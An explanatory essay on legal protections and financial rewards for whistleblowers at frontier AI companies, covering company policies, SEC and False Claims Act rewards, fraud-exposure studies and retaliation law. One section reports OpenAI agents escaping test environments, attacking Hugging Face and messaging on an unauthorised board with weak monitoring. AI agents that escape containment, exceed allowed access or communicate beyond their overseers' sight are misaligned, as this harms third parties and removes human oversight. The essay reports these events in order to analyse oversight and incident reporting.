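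Google DeepMind staff rely on the reporting system of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's helpline takes anonymous reports from employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns. Anonymous reporters must check back for any response because the company cannot contact them. Google's code gives a postal address for complaints to the audit committee about the chief executive and other senior leaders. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* forbids retaliation and lets staff report violations of law to a government agency, but it does not mention reporting a danger to an agency when no law has been broken.

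All three companies told the institute that they protect disclosures outside the company under every condition it listed. The question gave journalists and civil society groups as examples of recipients. But OpenAI added a note that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies, and the policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Only its appendix for the European Union mentions protection for going public, so an employee in San Francisco who relied on the survey answer and called a reporter could be accused of misconduct.

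### Can a worker enforce a company's promise?

An employee usually cannot directly enforce her company's policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company, but finds no binding language that creates rights beyond those in statute, and no way to appeal an outcome. It also notes that American technology companies' standard at-will terms typically preserve management's full discretion.

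Courts have refused to enforce very similar promises. In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone Company/NYNEX* (2001), a dismissed employee relied on a code of conduct that promised to protect people who reported violations. New York's highest court rejected his claim because the code also said it was not a contract. California's courts are somewhat more willing to find an implied promise in a company's policies, but the state's Supreme Court indicated in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000) that such a promise generally cannot override an at-will agreement the employee has signed.

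A published policy can still help a worker who has a claim under a statute. If the company promised to investigate and never did, or skipped its usual steps before firing her, her lawyer can use that as evidence that the stated reason for the dismissal was false.

AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally, and the National Whistleblower Center warns insiders against channels that company lawyers run. The 95% figure is weaker evidence against hotlines than it looks, because most successful SEC informants had also reported internally first, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it has not heard about.

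OpenAI's policy makes its firmest promise in the European Union, where the law requires it. There, the company promises not to reveal a whistleblower's identity beyond authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law demands it. In the main policy, which covers San Francisco, the company says only that it will share names with a limited number of people who need to know.

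## The case for paying people who report

A worker who wins a retaliation case can get back her job and lost pay, but a court cannot make other employers hire her. Few companies build frontier AI models, and many of their staff know one another, so an engineer known for reporting her employer may never find equivalent work. Supporters of whistleblower rewards conclude that the government should also pay informants, usually with a share of the money it recovers. Beri and Baker (2026) make this case for AI in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. The United States already has two large reward schemes, both designed for fraud.

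### The SEC's awards

Dodd-Frank set up a reward programme alongside its rule against retaliation. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information earns an award if the information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. She can stay anonymous, even to the SEC, if a lawyer files the tip for her, but she must identify herself before the SEC pays her.

Awards in a case must total between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who identified key witnesses and saved the staff much time, but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money. If 30% would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, provided that the informant gave more than limited help, did not delay and took no part in the misconduct. Otherwise, it considers how important the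 information was and how much the informant helped.

The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The average award was about $2.4 million. Awards totaled $60 million in fiscal 2025 and $255 million in fiscal 2024, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Future awards may be smaller because there is less money to share. The SEC obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief in fiscal 2026, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline.

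Most people who send tips to the SEC receive no award. In fiscal 2025 the agency received about 27,000 tips and gave awards to 48 people. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of those tips. Excluding them, there was about one award for every 300 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide to an insider's chances, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and many tips come from people who never worked at the company.

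### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue anyone who has defrauded the federal government. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit and call the person who brings it a relator. A defendant who loses owes three times the damages plus penalties, and the relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery.

The relator files the suit under seal, so at first only the government knows about it. The government has 60 days, which a court can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, she can continue alone. But Willett (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, said that "the claims remain the Government's to control". Brook Jackson had worked for Ventavia, which ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and her suit challenged the trials' scientific integrity.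 The government declined to join but later stepped in to end the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. In November 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of her suit and of a separate retaliation claim. The government could respond the same way to a relator who challenged the safety of an AI system it relied on.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, and such suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's settlements and judgments. The department's *Fraud Statistics* show that whistleblowers filed 31 in fiscal 1987, just after Congress increased the rewards. Senator Grassley led that reform, but his AI bill offers no rewards.

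Relators received only $330 million in fiscal 2025, about 6% of what their suits brought in, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026). Pending appeals probably explain much of the shortfall. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that three judgments still on appeal made up more than $2.8 billion of the year's total. If all three came from whistleblowers' suits, relators received about 13% of the remaining recoveries from their suits, much closer to the usual range.

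The act covers AI companies that sell to the government. If the hospital engineer's employer had won a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs by falsely stating that its model had passed its security tests, she might have a claim.

### The Zafirov case

Some judges think *qui tam* suits are unconstitutional. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they had defrauded Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed the case in 2024. Mizelle reasoned that a relator such as Zafirov wields so much federal power that she is an officer of the United States, whom only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint under the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

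The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. It held that relators are not officers, because they hold no continuing position. A relator's role ends with the case, earns her at most one payment and cannot pass to anyone else. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) stresses that the court left the district court to decide two other arguments, both based on the claim that the suits take executive power away from the president.

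Every appeals court to decide the question has upheld the suits. But three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question, and Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) says it is probably headed to the Court. Another appeals court has heard a similar challenge to a $1.64 billion award against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and has appointed a mediator. A ruling against relators would probably not threaten the SEC's awards, because the agency brings those cases itself and the informant only supplies information.

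### The engineer's choice

An engineer deciding whether to report has to compare a possible award with a possible career loss. Let *q* be the chance that her report earns an award, and *A* the award after tax and lawyers' fees. Let *r* be the chance that reporting ends her career in the field, *K* the cost to her if it does, and *S* what she could then expect to win back by suing for retaliation. If she cares only about money, she should report when

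*qA* > *r*(*K* − *S*).

The following numbers are invented. The engineer earns $1 million a year, much of it in company shares. If she loses her job, she can earn only $400,000 a year outside frontier AI, which costs her $6 million over ten years. She also forfeits $2 million in unvested shares, so *K* is $8 million. She puts *r* at one half and expects nothing from a lawsuit. If the SEC collects $100 million and awards her 20%, she might keep $10 million. She has documents but can't be certain that the agency will act, so she puts *q* at 10%.

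| Situation | Expected award | Expected loss | Is it worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $1 million | $4 million | No |
| She can expect to win back $3 million in court | $1 million | $2.5 million | No |
| The SEC collects four times as much | $4 million | $4 million | Break-even |
| Anonymity cuts *r* to 10% | $1 million | $0.8 million | Just |
| No law broken, so no sanction | Nothing | $4 million | No |

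In this example, reliable anonymity does more for her than quadrupling the award, though she may not get it if her team is small.

The formula overstates the value of rewards in some ways. Awards can take years to arrive, and few people with a mortgage would treat a one-in-ten chance of $10 million as equal to $1 million in hand. A large sanction could also reduce the value of the shares she already owns, and selling them before she reports could be insider trading.

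It also leaves out her conscience. People report with no prospect of payment, so some must value speaking out enough to accept the loss. In the first row, the engineer would have to value it at more than $3 million. A reward can change her decision without covering the whole loss, because it reduces what she would lose by doing what she already thinks is right.

### Evidence that rewards work

British financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014, partly because they had found no empirical evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports. Better evidence has appeared since.

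Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested the effect on fraud itself in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies already faced paid informants before Dodd-Frank, because state pension funds owned their shares and those states had their own false claims laws. Berger and Lee compared them with companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to paid informants. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the newly exposed group relative to the others. Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so the estimate depends on how researchers infer it. Dodd-Frank also introduced its reward and its ban on retaliation together, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the reward.

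Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos better isolated the effect of money in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They studied appeals court rulings that changed the financial incentives for False Claims Act suits in only some parts of the country. When the incentives rose, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in settlement. The larger share suggests that money did not mainly attract weak claims. The study measures reporting rather than misconduct, so it complements Berger and Lee's.

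Beri and Baker add a 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

Together, these are good evidence that rewards lead more people to report fraud, and fairly good evidence that rewards deter some of it. They are weaker evidence that rewards would work for AI safety. Fraud investigators can usually trace money and compare records, but in a safety case the experts may disagree about what a test result means.

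### False reports, late reports and mixed motives

Rewards can attract false tips as well as true ones. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If they succeed often, a company will expect fines whether or not it obeys the law, so it will have less reason to obey. An informant who lies to the SEC earns nothing unless the agency wins and collects sanctions. The SEC can also permanently bar people who keep making frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025.

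But sorting tips takes time. Beri and Baker cite criticism that 30 to 50 employees are too few to sort the tens of thousands of tips the SEC gets each year. A warning about a model due for release next month could be useless by the time someone reads it.

Late reports are a bigger problem for safety. An informant who gets a share of the sanction can gain by letting a fraud grow before reporting it. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, and the False Claims Act generally bars a second whistleblower from suing over the same facts, which gives people a reason to hurry. But both schemes pay for violations that have already happened, and a safety regulator would much rather hear about a danger before anyone is hurt.

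Employers also worry that the chance of winning millions will lead staff to bypass their managers. The SEC tries to prevent this by counting participation in a company's internal reporting system in an informant's favour. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, it also treats her information as received on the date of her internal report, so a colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime does not get ahead of her. Most people who received awards in 2016 had reported internally first, so rewards have evidently not stopped staff from using internal channels. *Qui tam* suits are harder on employers because the seal can keep them from learning of an allegation for a long time.

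Payment might also "crowd out" moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty might hold back if colleagues would assume she did it for the money. According to Beri and Baker, the experiments that Wallmeier reviewed conflict on this point. They also cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had brought False Claims Act suits and could expect large rewards. The whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This suggests that people can act on conscience even when they stand to be paid, but people tend to describe their own motives favorably, and the study could not include anyone who had stayed silent because of the prospect of payment.

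### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate tips from the whole AI industry. Their ten recommendations, published in March 2026, are:

1. pay informants a large percentage of the sanction;
2. set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law;
3. forbid retaliation, ideally with active enforcement;
4. offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
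5. accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform;
6. protect informants' identities with strong cybersecurity;
7. give the office enough staff and money to process tips;
8. publicise it through press releases and mandatory training;
9. build trust, for example through endorsements by officials and industry leaders;
10. consider adding an advice service for potential whistleblowers.

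Beri and Baker suggest paying more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the sanctions are large enough for that share to make up for the careers that AI staff would risk. The reward should always be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an informant could arrange a violation and split the profit. Auditors, who already have reasons to find wrongdoing, might receive less. Beri and Baker also warn against introducing very large sanctions and rewards all at once, because companies might then resist other regulation, such as audits.

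The advice service could be as valuable as the money. An engineer who is unsure whether she has reasonable cause to believe that her company is breaking the law could ask the service before risking her job. The service's opinion would be more useful if it counted in her favour in court, but that would require legislation.

Beri and Baker's 30 cases support protection more directly than they support rewards. At least 43% of the whistleblowers suffered career damage, and at least as many feared retaliation. Money was a motive in only eight cases and may have been the sole motive in just one, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Beri and Baker fairly reply that only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, but this also means the cases provide little evidence about what happens when the law does offer money. The sample also includes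 only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so the argument for rewards has to rest mainly on the studies of fraud.

An AI office could also help enforce export controls on chips or an international agreement on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to check that countries keep such an agreement. They rate these programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, unlike proposed devices for monitoring chips, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. A reward might weaken that loyalty, but a government determined to cheat can threaten informants with far worse than dismissal.

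### When there is no fine to share

Both American models pay a percentage of the money recovered from the company, so neither helps an engineer who warns of a lawful danger, because there is nothing to recover. Even where a company has broken an AI safety law, the fine may be too small to fund an adequate award. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is $300,000, less than a third of the invented engineer's pay for one year, and SB 53 does not offer an award at all. The larger sanctions that Beri and Baker call for would solve the problem of small fines, but they would not help engineers who report lawful dangers.

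A legislature could instead pay fixed sums from a fund. Software companies similarly pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting security flaws, whether or not the flaws break any law. The SEC pays its awards from a fund that held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, but that money comes from sanctions. A fund for reports of dangers that break no law would need another source, such as a levy on frontier developers.

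If rewards covered warnings about danger, someone would have to decide what each warning was worth. In a fraud case, having to win filters out bad claims, and the money collected gives a rough measure of the harm. There is no similar test when a warning leads a company to delay a release, because nobody can tell whether an accident would otherwise have happened. An informant paid according to the size of the danger would also have a reason to exaggerate it.

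A fund could avoid some of this by insuring the engineer's income. It would pay only if she made a protected disclosure and then lost her job, and the amount would depend on her lost pay rather than on the danger, so she would have little reason to exaggerate. The payment would also address the career loss that motivates the case for rewards. The fund would still have to determine whether she lost her job because of the report, the same question that makes retaliation cases slow.

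## Do employees reveal what outsiders miss?

The arguments for protecting employees who report misconduct and for paying them both depend on the assumption that employees know about misconduct that outsiders cannot find. The best test of this assumption comes from corporate fraud, because large frauds usually end in lawsuits and news coverage that leave enough of a record for researchers to work out who exposed each one.

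### Who exposed 216 frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who exposed fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder class actions. Law firms sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price, so few big frauds should be missing.

Then, to remove weak suits, they kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits over misconduct by others, such as underwriters, which left 230. Finally, they cut 14 cases in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements. Nearly all of the remaining 216 companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of these "frauds" may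 have been negligence or mistakes.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the exposure. They credited Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. In 64 cases the company revealed the fraud itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

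| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees revealed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, journalists' share rose to 24%. Access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but that advantage disappeared under the same weighting. Outsiders seem to find the biggest frauds well enough, perhaps because those frauds justify more investigation.

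The figure for employees is probably too low. If a newspaper story named no source, the researchers credited the journalist, although an employee may have tipped her off.

Employees also had good reason to stay anonymous. In 37% of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower concealed his or her identity (the figure is 45% in the paper's introduction). Of those whose names came out, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America. These employees had decided that speaking up was worth it, so colleagues who kept quiet may have faced even worse consequences.

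### Tips and famous cases

Fraud examiners give employees a larger role. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to Professional Security (2026), tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and CFO Brew reports that 55% of tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of the frauds. Tips of all kinds uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits did, the next most common method.

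But the survey mostly covers frauds that employers want to hear about. Insurance Journal, describing an earlier edition of the survey, defines occupational fraud as fraud that an organisation's own officers or staff commit against it. A company losing money to a dishonest purchasing manager will thank the clerk who reports him. The survey is good evidence that employees notice wrongdoing, but it provides little evidence about whether they report wrongdoing that their employer wants to hide.

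Beri and Baker studied that situation more directly. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and include government agencies as well as companies. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. The first figure is close to circular, because people who compile lists of whistleblowers look mainly for insiders and would probably leave out an outside auditor who exposed a fraud.

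Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the misconduct was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years, so either the whistleblowers found out late or their reports took a long time to work.

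At least 87% of those who spoke out had a moral motive, and at least a third also bore a grudge, though a grudge does not make a document false. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking out helped careers in 17% to 30% of cases.

### Frauds that nobody found

All of these researchers could count only misconduct that somebody revealed, which can badly understate how much only employees could expose. Suppose companies hide 1,000 frauds. Outsiders could discover 300 of them, and they expose 120. The other 700 leave traces only in internal files, and employees expose 25 of them because most who know are afraid to speak. A researcher would count 145 exposed frauds and credit employees with 17%, the same share that Dyck and colleagues found, even though only employees could have exposed 70% of the total.

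The same 17% would also result if outsiders could have found nearly everything but missed most of it, so the share alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

In the fraud study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are often available, and 14% in other industries. Health care employees probably don't know three times as much about their employers as other employees do, so the gap suggests that many people elsewhere knew something and kept quiet. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Health care also had a smaller share of frivolous suits, so the extra reports don't seem to have been mostly unfounded.

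The counts leave out successes too. If an employee complains and her manager stops the fraud early, nobody sues and no newspaper reports it.

### Haugen at Facebook

No comparable count seems to exist for technology companies, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them that September. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents described a programme called XCheck, which exempted millions of prominent users from some or all of the company's usual rule enforcement.

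Outside researchers could survey teenagers themselves, and some had, but they could not find out what Facebook had concluded from its own surveys or what its managers did with the results. XCheck is a better test of whether employees reveal what outsiders miss, because an outside body had already asked about it. When Facebook's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, asked about the system, Facebook replied that it affected only a small number of decisions. An employee's leaked documents later revealed what the board's questions had not, and the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

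Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within weeks of the first stories, and in 2023 dozens of states sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users. The company did not deny that the slide existed, but said that the figure described girls who already had body image problems, and that on eleven of the twelve issues in the survey, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents proved what Facebook had known about its users' answers, but did not settle how much harm Instagram causes.

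### Zatko at Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter from late 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He alleged that about half of the staff had access to sensitive live systems, that many servers ran outdated software, and that executives had misled the board and regulators. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

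Outsiders already knew part of this. In July 2020 a group led by a teenager tricked Twitter employees and took over the accounts of famous people, and New York's financial regulator criticised the company's security in a report that October. An FTC order from 2011 also required Twitter to have an independent assessor examine its security every two years for a decade. Even so, the public learned from Zatko, not from an assessor, how widely Twitter shared access.

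Zatko testified to the Senate in September 2022. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, added Zatko's allegations to his lawsuit, but completed the purchase in October before a court could test them. Unlike Bingham, Zatko found good work again when the federal government's cybersecurity agency hired him in 2023.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them in September, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said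 that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

Independent security researchers had found other weaknesses at OpenAI, including bugs that let them read employees' internal messages. They told the New York Times that the company at first disregarded them too. The researchers could find flaws that anyone on the internet could reach, but they could not see that test runs inside the company lacked monitoring.

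OpenAI had other clues as well. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in the weeks before the breach the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The employees had told the people in charge, who prioritized speed. No one outside OpenAI both knew about the problem and could do something about it. OpenAI did not tell Congress about the emails. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply to earlier questions had left the warnings out.

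A second set of warnings concerned information security inside OpenAI. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, that its main repository does not contain the model weights, and that it invests heavily in security. This evidence is weaker because it rests on anonymous accounts, and the two sides may be describing different parts of the same system.

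Hindsight makes both sets of warnings look better than they might have at the time. Reporters looked for them because something had gone wrong. Staff at any large company send worried emails, and newspapers rarely report the ones where the feared problem never occurs. The emails about monitoring prove that two employees had identified a real weakness, but a legislator cannot learn from them how often such warnings turn out to be right.

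### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the views of his seven posts at 169 million.

Coxon's three years covered both companies, not only the lab, as the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) stated. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. That is a real sacrifice, but four months is a short time to learn how a company makes its decisions.

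On the public record, Coxon's resignation was an expert judgement and not a disclosure of hidden facts. His claim that the companies are irresponsible is an opinion, but his colleagues confirmed the fact that staff fear extinction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Nobody had concealed this fear, however. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

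Hubinger came closer to disclosing something new when he added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon also argued, in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He inferred this from their incentives. If he had named a safety test that Anthropic had skipped, someone could have checked the claim.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but one senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. A subpoena could not settle that disagreement, because no document contains the answer.

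### Knowing a fact and being right about a risk

The engineer who tested the hospital model knows best what her test found, but others may be better at judging how likely an attack is or whether the model's benefits outweigh that risk. Working at the company helps her judge these questions too, because she can see unreleased models and how seriously her colleagues take problems. But much of the argument about catastrophe concerns events that have never happened, and an outsider can reason about those nearly as well as she can.

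Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that recruits people who worry about AI will have worried employees, and they will have read the same papers and talked to one another. But Coxon and his colleagues had money at stake in their company's success, so their alarm deserves more weight than the same warning from a competitor.

Most warnings mix checkable facts with judgements. An investigator could check Zatko's count of people with access to Twitter's live systems, while his view that the company had violated its FTC order was a legal judgement. The OpenAI emails were useful partly because they were concrete enough for an executive to have ordered better monitoring without first agreeing on how dangerous the models were.

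A reasonable-belief test can cover both kinds of claim, but whoever receives a report should handle them differently. An agency should ask the engineer for her log and compare it with what her managers recorded. It should ask Coxon for his reasons and ask other experts to assess them.

People like Coxon may also need legal protection from non-disparagement agreements. An agreement like the one OpenAI used to demand could have silenced him. A statute about reports to regulators would have done little for him, because he could make his argument without revealing anything confidential.

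### When auditors and evaluators could do the job

How much outsiders find depends partly on what the law requires of them. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that someone outside management revealed. Afterwards they exposed 24%, while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues could not separate the possible causes, which include greater liability, a duty to evaluate companies' internal controls, and a rule that independent directors must appoint the auditors. They had few cases from after the reform, so the shift may not have lasted. Still, it suggests that better audits can expose some of the fraud that whistleblowers now have to report.

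Auditors have their own reasons to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. An AI evaluator who needs the company's permission to test its next model has a similar reason to keep quiet.

Outside evaluators are the best substitute for employees when the hidden fact is something a model can do. Given access to the hospital model, an evaluator could repeat the engineer's test and get the same result without anyone risking a career. New York City's council has considered a bill that would require third-party validation of some AI systems before they are deployed in the city, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). It has also considered giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies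 pay. The two proposals would catch different problems. For example, a check before deployment would have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models attacked it during testing.

Incident reporting could help with that. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and wants the most serious cases investigated independently. If OpenAI had kept such a log and an outsider had read it, the earlier escapes might have led someone to stop the tests. But a company cannot log what it fails to notice. Automated monitoring may help companies notice more. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, although an incident is easier to catch when you already know it happened.

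METR's review also shows how much an outsider can learn with access to a company's records, since people had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved. But the review came after the damage, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

Employees are hardest to replace as sources when the hidden fact is a decision. An independent evaluator can discover that a model is dangerous, but would struggle to discover that managers knew, skipped a test, or responded to a warning by asking staff to work faster. Finding that out requires the right emails, and someone has to tell the evaluator that they exist. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill names independent evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell, so an engineer who directs an evaluator to a falsified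 test result has no clear protection.

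## Does a right to sue protect the people who report?

An engineer who tells a regulator what her managers decided may lose her job for it. American whistleblower law then mostly leaves her to bring a retaliation claim herself, usually while she has no salary. The value of that claim depends on how long it takes, what she has to prove and how often such claims succeed.

### From dismissal to judgment

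Suppose the hospital engineer works for a listed company that told investors that all its models pass their security tests. She objected to her manager in writing, and the company fired her three weeks later. She has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which will investigate it.

*Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, written for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, describes how OSHA handles a complaint. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the statute's minimum requirements, asks the company for its side and lets the worker reply. The investigator may then interview witnesses and read documents, and OSHA sometimes tries to mediate a settlement.

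If OSHA finds for the engineer, it can order the company to take her back while the case continues. Either side can object and get a new hearing before an administrative law judge at the department, then appeal to a review board and after that to a federal appeals court. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she can instead take her claim to a federal district court and ask for a jury.

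OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, while new complaints rose to 3,352. That is about 29 complaints per employee, up from 22 two years earlier. The Department of Labor has proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new civil rights office, which would handle claims under Sarbanes-Oxley and the other statutes that don't concern workplace safety.

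The engineer faces the same two-stage test in every forum. She must first show that her memo was a contributing factor in her dismissal. If she does, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

Suppose the company was laying off a tenth of its staff and would have had a 40% chance of choosing her without the memo. Her manager resented the memo and did not defend her, which raised the chance to 60%. Roughly speaking, she passes the first stage because the memo made her dismissal more likely, and the company fails the second because a 40% chance is far from clear proof that it would have dismissed her anyway. If her name had been on a dated list of layoffs before she wrote the memo, the company would probably win.

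### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to work independently of its traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to write reports that supported their business strategies. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint. He said he had received excellent performance reviews. UBS said it dismissed him in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

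A jury believed Murray and awarded him $903,300 after a trial that Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022) dates to 2017. Five years later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It held that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant does not have to show that the employer felt hostile toward him. A company breaks the law even if it moves a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier in a job with no SEC reporting duties. He still has to show that the company treated him differently because of his report.

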